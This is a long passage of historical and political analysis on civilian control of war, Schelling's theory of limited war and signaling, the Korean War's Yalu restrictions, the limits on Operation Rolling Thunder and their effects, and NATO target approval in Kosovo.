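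The Army historian Robert Williams goes further in Small Wars Journal's *It's Time to Ditch Huntington* (2025), arguing that autonomy lets the Army define its own mission, train for it and then confirm the choice in tests it designed itself. He blames this partly for America's failure to win long wars since 1945, but those wars differed in so many other ways that it is impossible to isolate Huntington's influence. The loop he describes is more persuasive, because it shows how options can narrow years before a crisis. An army that has prepared only for large battles will mostly have large battles to offer. John Garofano's 2008 article *Effective Advice in Decisions for War* traces the damage to inaccurate assessments before a war begins, and proposes that civilian and military leaders debate openly at that stage.

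The defense is weakest on the question of who should make the final decision. Feaver (2011), in *The Right to Be Right*, distinguishes professional supremacists, who think the main wartime danger is civilians ignoring or micromanaging the military, from civilian supremacists, who worry more about civilians failing to direct the key decisions. He had earlier said that elected officials have a "right to be wrong", a phrase that the historian Matthew Moten takes up in *Is the Pentagon at War Against America's Presidents?*, a roundtable review. The idea is that voters can dismiss a president who chooses badly, but not a general. An officer who blocks a foolish policy by withholding an alternative may be right about the policy, but he has taken the decision away from the official whom voters can hold accountable for it.

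Feaver thinks the surge supports neither camp. Bush's main commanders advised against it, so full deference would have meant no surge. If he had simply overruled them, Feaver argues, a revolt of the generals might have destroyed political support for the policy at home. Feaver thinks Bush's mixture of the two approaches worked better. Feaver served on Bush's National Security Council staff at the time, as Duck of Minerva's *Civ-Mil Relations in the 21st Century* notes, and the revolt is only a conjecture. But the case at least shows that a president can reject the generals' recommendation and still consult them.

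### A test for political content

A stricter test than the one Clausewitz's reasoning suggested is to suppose that officers knew and agreed on all the effects of each option, including how long it would take, who would probably die, what enemies and allies would conclude, and what it would rule out. The choice is political if the government could still have reason to prefer one option to another, and military if the options differ only in how much effort they take to do the same job.

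By this test, choosing between two equally safe supply roads is a military decision, but the choice of convoy speed was political. The choice between Cartwright's hybrid and McChrystal's campaign was also political, because even with perfect forecasts Obama would have had to decide how much an Afghan state was worth to the United States.

Nobody can run this test on every patrol, and traces of politics will turn up almost everywhere. It is more practical to apply five questions in advance to whole classes of decision:

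- Would an enemy, an ally or the public take it as a change in what the government wants?
- Would it be hard to reverse by the time the government next reviews the war?
- Does it move danger from one group of people to another?
- Could the number by which commanders judge it improve while the goal gets further away?
- Has the staff left out a course of action that the leaders would have wanted to see?

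If the answer to any of these questions is yes, there is reason to tell political leaders before acting, or to get their instructions in advance if there will be no time to ask. They may still leave the decision to the commander, who may well make it better, but they will do so knowingly. The last question is the hardest to answer from outside, because leaders cannot easily notice a missing option. They need a second source of advice, with a different job and equal access to them. The American command in Iraq had one in 2006, when the general in charge of fighting the insurgents and the general in charge of training Iraqi forces could both take their disagreement to the same superior.

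## Why does limited war make each operation a message to the enemy?

An enemy can rarely see a government's instructions to its generals, so it judges the government's aims by what their forces do. In a limited war, at least one side deliberately restricts its aims, weapons, targets or the area of fighting, and the enemy also has to guess how long the restraint will last. The American economist Thomas Schelling built a theory of war on this problem.

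Schelling (1966), in *Arms and Influence*, distinguishes taking something by force from making an opponent hand it over. A strong enough army can occupy a province whatever the enemy wants. To get the enemy to sign a treaty, it has to make holding out look worse than giving in, and for this "the power to hurt is bargaining power". The threat of pain pressures an enemy only while more damage can follow, because giving in cannot undo damage already done. Schelling therefore thought that a state trying to coerce an enemy should keep much of its capacity for damage in reserve.

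Winning too completely can also remove the people the winner needs to bargain with. In 1847 General Winfield Scott halted outside Mexico City after others persuaded him that an advance might scatter the officials who could make peace. Bismarck based his case for an armistice in 1871 on a similar worry.

### Limits that both sides can see

Enemies can seldom negotiate rules in the middle of a war. Schelling thought that they bargain tacitly instead, each proposing limits through its own conduct and watching whether the other keeps to them. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), a blog's selection from Schelling's chapter on the idiom of military action, explains why he thought such limits must be simple. An enemy can recognize the rule "no nuclear weapons" without discussion. If the rule allowed ten, it would be unclear why eleven was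 too many, and if it allowed them only against troops in the field, it would be unclear how near a village they could fall.

Geography works the same way. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) imagines troops who retreat to a river. Both armies recognize the river as the obvious place to make a stand, and each knows that the other does too. If the troops retreat beyond it, the enemy has no reason to expect them to stop anywhere in particular. The river may hold as a boundary even if it suits one side better than the other, since there may be no other line that both sides expect to hold.

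In a limited war, choices that look technical carry political weight. When the United States helped the French in Indochina, it sent equipment but no troops, and an enemy could recognize that limit. Schelling thought the United States could have added aircraft and still shown where it would stop, because "air only" is also a distinct category. A government that sends some infantry cannot easily show how much more it will send. A staff might compare a squadron with a battalion only by the damage each would do, and miss that sending the battalion would change what the enemy expected next.

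The form of a reply also matters. Schelling noticed that governments tend to reply in kind, so that if Moscow restricted American diplomats' travel, Washington would restrict Soviet diplomats' travel. Syrian artillery had often fired on Israeli outposts and drawn ground fire in return. When it fired on civilians in late 1964, Israel responded with aircraft. Schelling had heard that the Israelis chose aircraft partly because the Syrians had broken the routine and deserved a response that broke it too, even at the risk of a wider war.

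### Raising a shared risk

A threat to start a nuclear war deliberately is hard to believe, because a government that carried it out might destroy its own country. Schelling's alternative was "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government can do something that makes nuclear war through panic, accident or a local commander's mistake somewhat more likely, and leave its opponent to decide whether to keep sharing the danger.

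Suppose two governments are quarreling over a territory that is worth 20 units to the first and 10 to the second. Giving way counts as zero, and a disaster would cost each of them 100. In every round in which neither gives way, there is a chance *p* of disaster, which is 2 percent in the first round and rises by two points each time. Even a government that is sure its rival will give way right after the next round should stay in only if

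(1 − *p*) × value of the territory > *p* × cost of disaster.

At 8 percent, the second government's expected gain is still positive, at 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 100 = 1.2. At 10 percent it is −1, so the second government gives way before the fifth round. The first government could have stayed in through a round at 16 percent.

If both governments hold out as long as they can hope to gain, they go through four rounds. The chance of disaster over those rounds is about 19 percent, although neither government ever accepted more than 8 percent in any one round. If the second government had known how much its rival cared, it would have conceded at the start. Each side runs the risk partly to find out the other's limit, so it will study a patrol or a troop movement as evidence of how far the other will go.

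Herman Kahn, a physicist who became a nuclear strategist, arranged such steps into an escalation ladder in *On Escalation* (1965). Escalation is a rise in the violence or scope of a conflict, especially across a line both sides had observed. Kahn's ladder has 44 rungs, from a crisis that is mostly for show to "spasm or insensate war". The six thresholds that divide the rungs into groups include the first use of nuclear weapons and the first attack on a superpower's homeland. Kahn also noted that a country can escalate by fighting harder, by widening the area of fighting or by opening a conflict somewhere else.

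The ladder gives planners a common vocabulary, but it also makes escalation look more orderly than it is. An enemy may see a threshold where the planner sees an ordinary step, or may skip several rungs. In the Korean War, much had already depended on a single line.

### The bridges on the Yalu

After North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, MacArthur commanded the United Nations force that came to the South's defense. His landing at Inchon in September broke the North Korean army. Washington and the United Nations had set out to restore the South, but now accepted an advance across the 38th parallel to unify the country. The Chinese region of Manchuria lay across the Yalu River from North Korea.

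By early November Chinese troops were fighting in Korea. On November 5, MacArthur ordered bombers to destroy the Korean ends of the Yalu bridges. When Washington heard of the order, the Joint Chiefs told him to postpone any bombing within five miles of the border. He protested that men and supplies were pouring across and that each hour of delay would cost lives. Within a day, President Harry Truman allowed the bombing on condition that the aircraft stay out of Chinese airspace.

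The bombers therefore had to approach along the river instead of taking the easiest line over each bridge. Anti-aircraft guns fired at them from the Chinese bank, and MiG-15 fighters took off from Manchurian airfields and returned there to safety. By the end of the month, American aircraft had cut only some of the bridges. The river was freezing, so soldiers could soon walk across, and most of the Chinese force was already in Korea. MacArthur also wanted to let his pilots chase the MiGs a few miles into Manchuria, but Washington consulted allied governments, and they objected.

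The request made tactical sense. American airmen were dying because the enemy had a base they could not attack. But attacking it would also have changed what the war was about. China had a defense treaty with the Soviet Union, and strikes on Manchuria might have drawn in both countries. The United States also had a sanctuary. Schelling noted that the enemy did not bomb the vital port of Pusan, the American bases in Japan or American ships at sea. An attack across the Yalu would have given China and the Soviet Union less reason to leave those targets alone.

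The choice also depended on what else the United States wanted to defend. In December 1950 the Joint Chiefs decided to send no more reinforcements to Korea, because Europe would come first in a general war. If the forces already in Korea could not hold, they would leave. Fighting China in earnest would have required the troops the Joint Chiefs held back.

A Chinese offensive had by then driven the United Nations force into retreat. MacArthur proposed to blockade China, bomb its industry and use Chinese Nationalist troops from Taiwan, and the Joint Chiefs refused. In March 1951, with the front back near the 38th parallel, Truman was preparing to offer talks when MacArthur publicly threatened China with a wider war and offered to meet the enemy commander. On April 5 the Republican leader in the House of Representatives read aloud a letter in which MacArthur had written, "There is no substitute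 for victory." Truman dismissed him on April 11.

MacArthur wrote as if everyone knew what victory in Korea would be. Truman wanted to save South Korea without a war against China, so he could end the fighting near the 38th parallel and call that success. The two men disagreed about the war's aim, and their earlier quarrel over the bridges and airfields was partly about that too.

Truman never allowed the bombing of Manchuria, so nobody can know whether it would have brought on a wider war. The way both sides kept the war limited is better evidence for Schelling's theory. Soviet pilots secretly flew many of the MiGs, and American officials who learned of this kept quiet, partly to avoid public pressure to retaliate. This supports Schelling's claim that even a restrained war needs some collaboration between enemies.

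### The war that still had to be fought

The political scientist Stephen Rosen thought Americans had learned this lesson too well. In *Vietnam and the American Theory of Limited War* (1982), he complained that theorists had treated limited war as diplomacy and left out combat. Schelling had written that his theory was not concerned with "the efficient application of violence". Robert Osgood, in *Limited War* (1957), wanted political leaders to direct such wars centrally, without letting battlefield needs shape policy.

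Rosen found the effects in the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's internal history of the Vietnam War. In 1962 officials in Washington discussed night patrols and whether South Vietnamese troops should hold villages or only raid them. By 1964, as the stakes grew, they were asking what each deployment would convey to Hanoi. In March 1965 General Maxwell Taylor, the American ambassador in Saigon, asked how the incoming troops should fight. He suggested a 60-day experiment with the first Marines to see whether American infantry could adapt to a guerrilla war. Washington did not answer his questions, and within a month it had authorized 82,000 troops.

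This is strong evidence that officials neglected the fighting, but weaker evidence that the theory caused the neglect. Rosen writes that officials used signaling to put off risky decisions. Many of them also distrusted the generals, and in 1966 Johnson told Westmoreland that he hoped the general would not "pull a MacArthur on me". Military Strategy Magazine's *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines* notes that Schelling advised John McNaughton, the assistant secretary of defense who drafted some of the main options for Vietnam, but calls the extent of Schelling's role unclear. Schelling later denied that his theories had directly influenced policy. Arms Control Wonk (2017) similarly argues that his earlier work described how he saw governments already manipulating risk.

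Rosen also concedes that "others watch American actions and draw conclusions from them". He objects to choosing an operation for the conclusion it might produce when nobody has worked out whether it will succeed. He is right, and Schelling's theory gives another reason to agree, because an enemy that sees an army fail repeatedly will doubt that the army's government can keep going, whatever the army's presence was meant to convey.

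### Misreading and delay

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that leaders fit new information into what they already believe. They tend to see an opponent's actions as more planned than they are, and to assume that their own peaceful intentions are obvious.

In early October 1950, during the Korean War, the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, told the Indian ambassador that China would intervene if American troops crossed the 38th parallel. Washington thought the ambassador too friendly to Beijing and largely dismissed the warning as a bluff. When Chinese troops broke off their first attacks in early November, MacArthur's headquarters remained confident enough to continue its advance. The Chinese commander, Peng Dehuai, had pulled back to draw MacArthur's forces deeper into the mountains. In mid-November Truman publicly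 promised that he had no intention of carrying the war into China, but the Chinese could see his army advancing toward their border.

These mistakes are a reason to doubt finely graded signals, such as a slightly larger raid meant to show slightly more resolve. They are a weaker reason to doubt Schelling's simple limits, which he proposed because enemies communicate badly. Even so, a clear limit did not keep China out of the Korean War. MacArthur's forces could respect the Yalu as a boundary and still alarm China by marching up to it. Schelling thought China entered mainly to stop the Americans from conquering all of Korea, not because of a sudden breach of a rule. He also thought the Americans could have stopped at the narrow "waist" of North Korea, since advancing that far would not have implied going further.

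Officers had a more practical complaint, and it was a sound one. Raising pressure gradually gives the enemy time to disperse its supplies, strengthen its defenses and get used to the pain. In 1964 the Joint Chiefs objected to wasting time on "another protracted series of messages". Colonel Harry Summers, writing in The Wilson Quarterly, likewise criticized Johnson and his advisers for stressing signals over military measures. Biddle (2020), in *Coercion Theory*, thinks part of the trouble is that officers are less familiar with coercion theory than academics are, which makes it harder for officers and civilians to understand each other.

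Schelling accepted much of it. In battle, he wrote, holding resources back too long can be disastrous. He thought a slow pace made sense for a campaign of punishment that met little resistance, but not for one that had defenses to overcome. North Vietnam built such defenses during the bombing. In 1965 the American military asked to attack the first North Vietnamese anti-aircraft missile sites before they were finished. Westmoreland later wrote that McNaughton scoffed at the idea that the North Vietnamese would use them, though Rosen cautions that Westmoreland seems to have heard the story secondhand.

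The complaint shows that gradual pressure can work out worse than its designers expect, but not that a sudden blow carries no message. Johnson valued slow escalation because it would let him ease off if China threatened to enter the war, and a heavy opening attack would have left China less time to learn how far he meant to go. Rosen doubts that the full-scale bombing the generals recommended would have ended the war on American terms either.

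A planner who ignores signaling still affects what the enemy believes. The Marines who landed at Da Nang in March 1965 were chosen partly because they could supply themselves over a beach while the port facilities were poor. McNaughton tried at the last moment to send a lighter airborne brigade instead, but failed. The Pentagon's historians inferred that he worried the Marines' heavy equipment would suggest to Hanoi that the Americans had come to stay. In April Johnson approved "more active use" of the Marines and told officials to avoid any appearance of a sudden policy change. That might keep the change out of American newspapers for a while, but the North Vietnamese could learn about it from the Marines' patrols.

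## What did the limits on bombing North Vietnam achieve?

On March 2, 1965, 104 American and 19 South Vietnamese aircraft attacked a supply depot and a small naval base in North Vietnam. The raid opened Operation Rolling Thunder, a 43-month bombing campaign that Parks (1982) counts among the most controversial in American history. Officials in Washington had chosen the targets and the timing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Rolling Thunder*, and almost two weeks passed before the next mission. Many commanders blamed such limits for the campaign's failure, both during the war and long after it.

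### Two plans

In August 1964 the Joint Chiefs proposed a faster campaign to McNamara, with a list of 94 targets. *The JCS 94-Target List* (Kamps 2001) prints the list and the plan for attacking it. Over thirteen weeks, American aircraft would hit roads and bases in southern North Vietnam, then the railways to China, then the ports and the depots around Hanoi and Haiphong, the main harbor, and finally the remaining targets, including industry. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a version that would have covered all 94 targets in 20 days.

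That November, McNaughton and William Bundy of the State Department set out a slower alternative. The bombing would start with supply routes and move north in steps, so that the United States could stop, continue or speed up at any point. Kamps found that their draft had contained a sentence, later struck out, saying that the Chiefs' option probably had the best chance of getting a settlement. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 a*, the volume on the air war, records that the civilians apparently agreed with the military that gradual bombing would put less pressure on Hanoi. They still chose it because they thought all-out bombing was far more likely to widen the war and was out of proportion to their limited aims.

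### Packages and lunches

At first Washington accepted bombing proposals only one week at a time. Senior officials at the Defense Department, the State Department and the White House reviewed each package, and officials discouraged longer plans because they might give commanders too much latitude. Johnson settled many of the hard cases at his Tuesday lunch. The regular guests were Secretary of State Dean Rusk, McNamara and the national security adviser, first McGeorge Bundy and then Walt Rostow, usually with the press secretary. No military officer attended regularly until late 1967, when General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, began to do so. Until then the Chiefs relied mainly on memoranda and on McNamara to put their case.

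*Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson* records one round of target choices. Johnson's advisers would accept nine barracks, ammunition and supply depots. They would defer a steel plant, a cement plant and six power plants. They would also defer a large ammunition depot near Haiphong, because bombing it might kill many civilians.

Johnson is supposed to have boasted that the airmen could not bomb an outhouse without his approval, but most missions did not work that way. Fixed targets on the Chiefs' list needed per-target approval, meaning that political leaders approved or refused each one. Most attacks were armed reconnaissance, in which pilots patrolled roads and railways and struck what they found. For these, Washington used category approval, setting the types of target, the areas and the number of flights allowed, and leaving the airmen to choose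 individual targets. In 1965 about three-quarters of attack sorties (flights by a single aircraft) were of this kind. In 1966, fewer than one in a hundred sorties over the North hit a fixed target on the Chiefs' list, according to a Senate report reprinted in Rolling Thunder Remembered's *6 September 1967 Stennis IV of IX Nature and Effect of Restrictions*. The senators cited the figure to show how hard it was to get approval for important targets. It also shows that civilians left most of the daily choices to the military, within limits they had set.

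### What each limit was for

Most of the limits below appear in *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 a*. The restriction on heavy bombers appears in *To Hanoi and Back*, an official Air Force history.

| Limit | How it worked | Political purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Short target packages | Washington approved fixed targets for one week at a time, later for two | To adjust the pressure to Hanoi's reactions |
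| Zones around Hanoi and Haiphong | In 1965 aircraft generally stayed 30 nautical miles from central Hanoi and 10 from central Haiphong. From December 1966 only the President could authorize a strike within 10 miles of Hanoi, and a similar rule covered Haiphong | To hold valuable targets under threat, spare civilians and avoid Soviet ships |
| Buffer along the Chinese border | Aircraft stayed 25 to 30 nautical miles away | To keep stray aircraft out of China and give it no reason to enter the war |
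| No mining of Haiphong | From February 1967 Johnson allowed mines only in other waterways | To avoid a confrontation with the Soviet Union, whose ships used the port |
| Little use of B-52 heavy bombers | Fighter-bombers flew nearly all the strikes | To avoid provoking China |
| Pauses | Five days in May 1965, 37 days from December 24, 1965, and short holiday truces | To test whether Hanoi would negotiate, and to show critics that Washington had tried |

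Fear of China influenced nearly all of these decisions. Johnson believed that a total assault would lose him control of the war, and that "the Chinese reaction would be instant and total", as Rolling Thunder Remembered's *Operation Rolling Thunder* quotes him. Under Secretary of State George Ball argued in January 1966 that if the Americans bombed North Vietnam's airfields, its fighters might move to bases in China. The Americans would then have to leave those bases alone, as they had done with bases across the Yalu in the Korean War, or bomb China and risk bringing in the Soviet Union. Wider bombing would also lead the North to install more anti-aircraft missiles, and destroying them would kill the Soviet and Chinese technicians who helped to run them.

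The fear of war with China had a factual basis. In 1965 China warned through other governments that it would fight if the United States attacked its territory. More than 300,000 Chinese soldiers served in North Vietnam over the next few years, repairing railways and firing anti-aircraft guns. In August 1967 the Chinese shot down two American planes that had strayed over China.

But officials also overestimated the danger of bombing some targets. Ball predicted that sustained bombing would probably lead to war with China within six to nine months, which did not happen. In December 1965, Richard Helms of the CIA correctly estimated that neither China nor the Soviet Union would actively enter the war if the Americans bombed the North's petroleum stores. Johnson allowed attacks on those stores in 1966 and on airfields in 1967 without bringing either power into open war. A defender of gradualism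 can reply that Beijing tolerated these attacks because they came one at a time and because Johnson never invaded the North. The record fits that explanation, but also the simpler one that China never intended to fight over petroleum stores.

In August 1965 McNamara gave senators two further reasons for sparing the petroleum at Haiphong. He doubted that destroying it would affect supplies to the South, and he said General Westmoreland believed the enemy would retaliate by attacking the dumps outside Saigon, which held 80 percent of South Vietnam's stored petroleum. Sparing Haiphong's petroleum to protect those dumps was the kind of reciprocal restraint that Schelling had described.

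McNamara wanted a bombing pause to give Hanoi a way out that saved face, and also to prepare the American public for heavier bombing if Hanoi did not take it. McNaughton called this method a "ratchet" in a penciled note. Rusk at first opposed the long pause, arguing that Washington would be playing an important card with no sign that Hanoi would respond. McNaughton answered that Washington could play the card again and again. Hanoi offered nothing that Washington would accept, and the Chiefs complained that the enemy had used the pause to move supplies.

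Close control did not always keep the bombing consistent with diplomacy. In early December 1966, while contacts with Hanoi through Polish diplomats seemed promising, American aircraft struck targets in Hanoi that Washington had approved. North Vietnam claimed extensive damage to civilian areas after the heaviest attacks, on December 13 and 14. Johnson imposed the ten-mile zone only after worldwide protests. Approving a target was of limited use if nobody checked again, on the day of the attack, whether the strike would interfere with the government's other aims.

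### What the bombing achieved

American aircraft flew about 55,000 sorties over North Vietnam in 1965, nearly half of them attacks. Library of War's *Operation Rolling Thunder* gives 304,000 sorties for the whole Rolling Thunder campaign, and RallyPoint's *U.S. Jets Strike Targets in North Vietnam* gives more than 643,000 tons of bombs. Neither site is a strong authority, but the tonnage is of the same order as the million tons that the historian Clodfelter (2015) gives for Rolling Thunder and the 1972 campaigns together.

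Intelligence analysts estimated that the bombing had done about $86 million in damage by mid-July 1966. In 1965 alone, the Soviet Union and China had sent North Vietnam aid worth an estimated $250 million to $400 million, roughly three to five times as much. Most North Vietnamese farmed rice, and modern industry produced about 12 percent of the country's output. The bombing still imposed hardship. Several hundred thousand people worked to keep the transport system running, building bypass roads, replacing bridges with ferries and moving traffic at night.

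Supplies still went south, partly because the forces there needed so little from the North. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 a* estimates that they needed a few tons a day in 1965, which a handful of trucks could carry. Troop infiltration rose from the equivalent of three battalions a month in late 1964 to as many as twelve a month by late 1965. The bombing did not prevent this fourfold increase, though we cannot tell from these figures what would have happened without it.

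The best test of the commanders' case came in 1966, when Johnson lifted the limit on bombing petroleum storage. The Chiefs had pressed for these attacks since November 1965, expecting them to cut infiltration directly. Johnson put them off at a Tuesday lunch in March because of political turmoil in South Vietnam. He approved them around the end of May, then waited while a Canadian diplomat visited Hanoi. Bad weather and a press leak delayed the strikes several more days, until June 29. A month later the bombers had destroyed 70 percent of the North's large storage capacity, but by September American intelligence could find no sign of a fuel shortage. The North Vietnamese had dispersed their stocks and kept importing fuel, and trucks in Laos used less than 5 percent of the North's petroleum.

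That summer a group of mostly academic scientists, working through the Institute for Defense Analyses' Jason division, reviewed the campaign for McNamara. They concluded that the bombing had had "no measurable direct effect" on Hanoi's ability to support operations in the South at their current level. They thought political limits had made the bombing less effective but could not alone explain its failure. They doubted that mining the harbors and removing the geographic limits would seriously impair the flow of supplies, and they found no firm basis for saying that any feasible level of effort would achieve the campaign's goals. They proposed instead a barrier of mines and sensors across the infiltration routes. It would have cost about $800 million a year, and they expected the North Vietnamese to learn to get around it.

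In its evaluation for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Joint Staff treated the air campaign and the ground fighting as a single conflict that could not be properly assessed in pieces, and saw this as a reason to give the bombing more credit. The Jason scientists similarly criticized official analysis for tabulating bomb damage separately from the war in the South, but they concluded that nobody knew how damage in the North affected Hanoi's decisions.

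McNamara had largely lost faith in the bombing by the time Senator John Stennis opened hearings on it in August 1967. On the first day, Johnson's government added 16 targets, six of them inside the Hanoi zone, which looks like an attempt to soften the criticism. The commanders testified that civilians had wasted their airpower, and McNamara answered them. The senators sided with the commanders, writing in the Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee's *Air War Against North Vietnam* (1967) that gradualism and overly restrictive controls had "shackled the true potential of airpower".

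### Did the limits lose the campaign?

According to the foreword to Van Staaveren's *Gradual Failure* (2002), an official history, the Air Force had never operated with "so many restraints and to so little effect". Both parts of that are true, and the dispute is over whether the restraints caused the poor results.

Admiral Ulysses S. Grant Sharp, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, was more cautious about the bombing's results early in the campaign than he later became. After fourteen weeks, in a *Telegram From the Commander in Chief, Pacific (Sharp) to the Joint Chiefs*, he called any assessment inconclusive, although he thought Washington was more likely to underrate the results than to exaggerate them. By 1967 he was repeatedly asking for wider attacks around Hanoi and Haiphong, and he later titled his memoir *Strategy for Defeat*.

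Kamps supplies the best evidence for Sharp's side. In September 1964 North Vietnam had about 1,400 anti-aircraft guns, and at the end of that year it had 34 fighters and no anti-aircraft missiles. By October 1968 it had 7,500 guns, 75 fighters and some 200 missile sites, and had shot down hundreds of American aircraft. A fast opening attack would have met far weaker defenses. According to *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 b*, the field commands felt that the restrictions led to American deaths, and they were very probably right.

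It is unclear whether a fast attack would have changed Hanoi's policy. Kamps quotes Bui Tin, a former North Vietnamese staff officer, who said in 1995 that concentrated bombing would have hurt and that the slow expansion "didn't worry us". But when asked how the Americans could have won, he said they should have used ground troops to cut the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the supply route through Laos.

Clodfelter argued the opposing case in *The Limits of Air Power* (1989), though he accepted that the controls blunted the bombing. Johnson had what Clodfelter calls negative objectives, such as avoiding a wider war and protecting his domestic program, and these worked against his aim of a stable, non-communist South Vietnam. But Clodfelter also blamed the air commanders, who in his view still believed that destroying a country's vital industries would break its ability and will to fight. Before 1972 the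 enemy in the South fought mostly as guerrillas, who needed little that bombers could destroy.

Kamps shows that Clodfelter was unfair to the planners. Only eight of the 113 entries he counts on the target list were industrial, and the Joint Chiefs left those until the final two weeks. Most of the rest were transport links, depots, barracks and headquarters. Kamps is also right that regular North Vietnamese regiments were fighting in the South from the end of 1964, but this does not justify the bombing plan. Those regiments still moved on foot, and they could limit how much ammunition they needed by avoiding combat when supplies ran low.

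*Bombing to Win* (Pape, 1996) compared more than thirty air campaigns and concluded that bombing coerces a government when it defeats that government's military strategy, while attacks on its economy, people or leaders seldom work. On this view, Rolling Thunder failed because Hanoi's strategy could survive the loss of almost anything American aircraft could reach. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, quotes Pape's judgment that there is "no evidence" that the heavy attacks of 1967 would have worked better in 1965. This doesn't prove that they would have failed, since nobody tried them then. But the results of the strikes on petroleum and the power grid count against Sharp's view. By late May 1967 American aircraft had destroyed 87 percent of North Vietnam's generating capacity, and supplies still got through.

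### The bombing of 1972

Sharp's supporters point to President Richard Nixon's two Linebacker campaigns. In the spring of 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South with more than 100,000 troops, tanks and heavy artillery. In May Nixon mined Haiphong and began Linebacker I, which lasted until October and helped stop the offensive. In December, when peace talks broke down, he sent B-52s against Hanoi and Haiphong for eleven days in Linebacker II. North Vietnam returned to the talks and signed an agreement in January 1973.

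Nixon lifted limits that Johnson had kept, but much else had changed by 1972. North Vietnam's army was now using tanks and heavy guns, which need fuel and shells every day, so it depended on railways, bridges and depots that aircraft could hit. Nixon visited Beijing in February and Moscow in May, and both governments wanted better relations with Washington, so mining Haiphong was much less dangerous than it had been in 1965. Laser-guided bombs also let a few aircraft destroy bridges such as the one at Thanh Hoa, which had been on the list of 94 and had survived years of attacks.

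Nixon also wanted less from Hanoi. The January agreement returned American prisoners and let the remaining American troops leave, but it allowed North Vietnamese forces already in the South to stay, and its terms were close to those of a draft from the previous October. Kamps cites the analyst Douglas Pike, who thought that similar bombing in early 1965 would probably have got Hanoi's forces out of South Vietnam. The 1972 bombing did not get them out, and North Vietnam conquered the South in 1975.

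Civilians continued to examine targets under Nixon. A briefing paper in the Nixon Library, prepared for the meeting on the mining of Haiphong, recommends asking the chairman of the Joint Chiefs for a detailed review of each of about 25 targets. Nixon also suspended attacks near Hanoi while he was in Moscow.

The comparison therefore cannot show what unlimited bombing would have done in 1965. It shows that the danger of a wider war depended on diplomacy, so a limit that made sense in one year could be unnecessary in another. It also fits Pape's account better than Sharp's, because the bombing worked best when the opposing army needed what it destroyed.

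### Whose decision it was, and how well they made it

Civilians were entitled to set the main limits. Even with an accurate forecast of how much each target would hurt North Vietnam, Johnson would still have had to decide how much risk of war with China and how much danger to civilians in Hanoi to accept for South Vietnam. He would also have had to decide how much weight to give allies such as Britain, whose prime minister urged him not to bomb the petroleum stores. Sharp had not been elected to make those decisions. But some of Washington's control went further than this reasoning could justify. Choosing which of two similar bridges on the same road to hit first was a military decision unless something nearby made it political, and pilots had good reason to resent it when Washington made that choice.

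The quality of the civilians' decisions is harder to defend. They did keep the war from spreading to China and the Soviet Union, and given what had happened in Korea, it was reasonable to accept a less effective campaign to prevent that. But they never settled what the bombing was for. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Bombing as Policy Tool Vietnam* lists five aims, among them cutting infiltration, breaking Hanoi's will and raising morale in the South. Avoiding what Hanoi valued most made little sense if the aim was to break its will, and a campaign to stop supplies could have stayed in North Vietnam's southern provinces, as some of Johnson's advisers urged in 1967. The government moved between these two aims and extended the campaign northward after its own analysts had reported that it was achieving neither.

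The Chiefs share the blame, because they kept recommending the same expansion after the petroleum strikes had failed. But for more than two years there was usually no officer at the lunch to explain the losses of aircraft and crews a limit would cause, or to answer questions about what striking the next target was supposed to achieve. Johnson could have discussed these questions with an officer and still refused the expansion. In late October 1967 Wheeler asked him to shrink the prohibited zones to three nautical miles around Hanoi and one and a half around Haiphong. The officials at the White House lunch on November 9 turned him down.

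## What happened when NATO governments approved targets in Kosovo?

In 1999 several NATO governments shared the job of approving targets, which Johnson had done at his Tuesday lunch. Kosovo was a province of Serbia, which together with Montenegro made up Yugoslavia, and most Kosovars were ethnic Albanians. On March 24, after talks had failed, NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to stop its forces from killing the Albanians and driving them from their homes. *NATO's 'Humanitarian War' over Kosovo* (Roberts 1999) lists five demands the alliance made of the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milosevic: end the killing, withdraw his forces from Kosovo, admit an international force, let the refugees return and accept a political settlement. The campaign, Operation Allied Force, lasted 78 days.

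All 19 members had to agree before NATO could start bombing, and most of their leaders expected Milosevic to yield within days. Lambeth (2001) counts 51 approved targets at the outset, 35 of them connected with air defense, in *NATO's Air War for Kosovo*, a RAND study for the US Air Force. When Milosevic held out, NATO had to work out how to approve many more targets while fighting, and the process did not run smoothly until late April.

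### From proposal to strike

A fixed target, such as a bridge or a headquarters, went through roughly these steps:

1. Analysts at an American intelligence center in Molesworth, England, collected satellite pictures, drone footage and other intelligence. The Americans proposed most of the targets, though allies could propose them too.
2. Planners at NATO's military headquarters in Belgium and the US European Command in Stuttgart compiled a folder on each target. They assessed its military value and the likely harm to civilians, and lawyers checked it against the laws of war.
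3. After a joint board had vetted the target, it went to Admiral James Ellis, who commanded NATO's forces in southern Europe, and then to General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander. Clark personally reviewed every one.
4. If a target was politically significant or close to civilians, Washington, London and Paris could each review it. France also insisted on reviewing targets in Montenegro.
5. Planners in Germany chose the aim points and bombs, and the American fleet in the Mediterranean did the same for cruise missiles. The air operations center in Vicenza, Italy, then assigned aircraft.

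According to Lambeth, the other 16 governments voted only on new categories of target, not on individual aim points. But Lieutenant General Michael Short, who commanded the air campaign, recalled that Rome and Berlin also approved individual targets. He may have been thinking partly of a separate check, in which each country decided whether its own aircraft could attack the targets he had assigned them.

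GAO's *Kosovo Air Operations* (2001), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, has the best figures on delay. Of the 778 fixed targets that the commanding general had approved, 495, or about 64 percent, also needed approval from someone above him. That often took another two weeks, and more than 150 targets were still waiting when the war ended. Later in the campaign, he could approve a fixed target himself if a strike was likely to cause fewer than 20 civilian casualties. This was an early civilian-casualty threshold, a number of expected civilian deaths or injuries above which a strike needs higher approval. American forces have used such thresholds in later wars.

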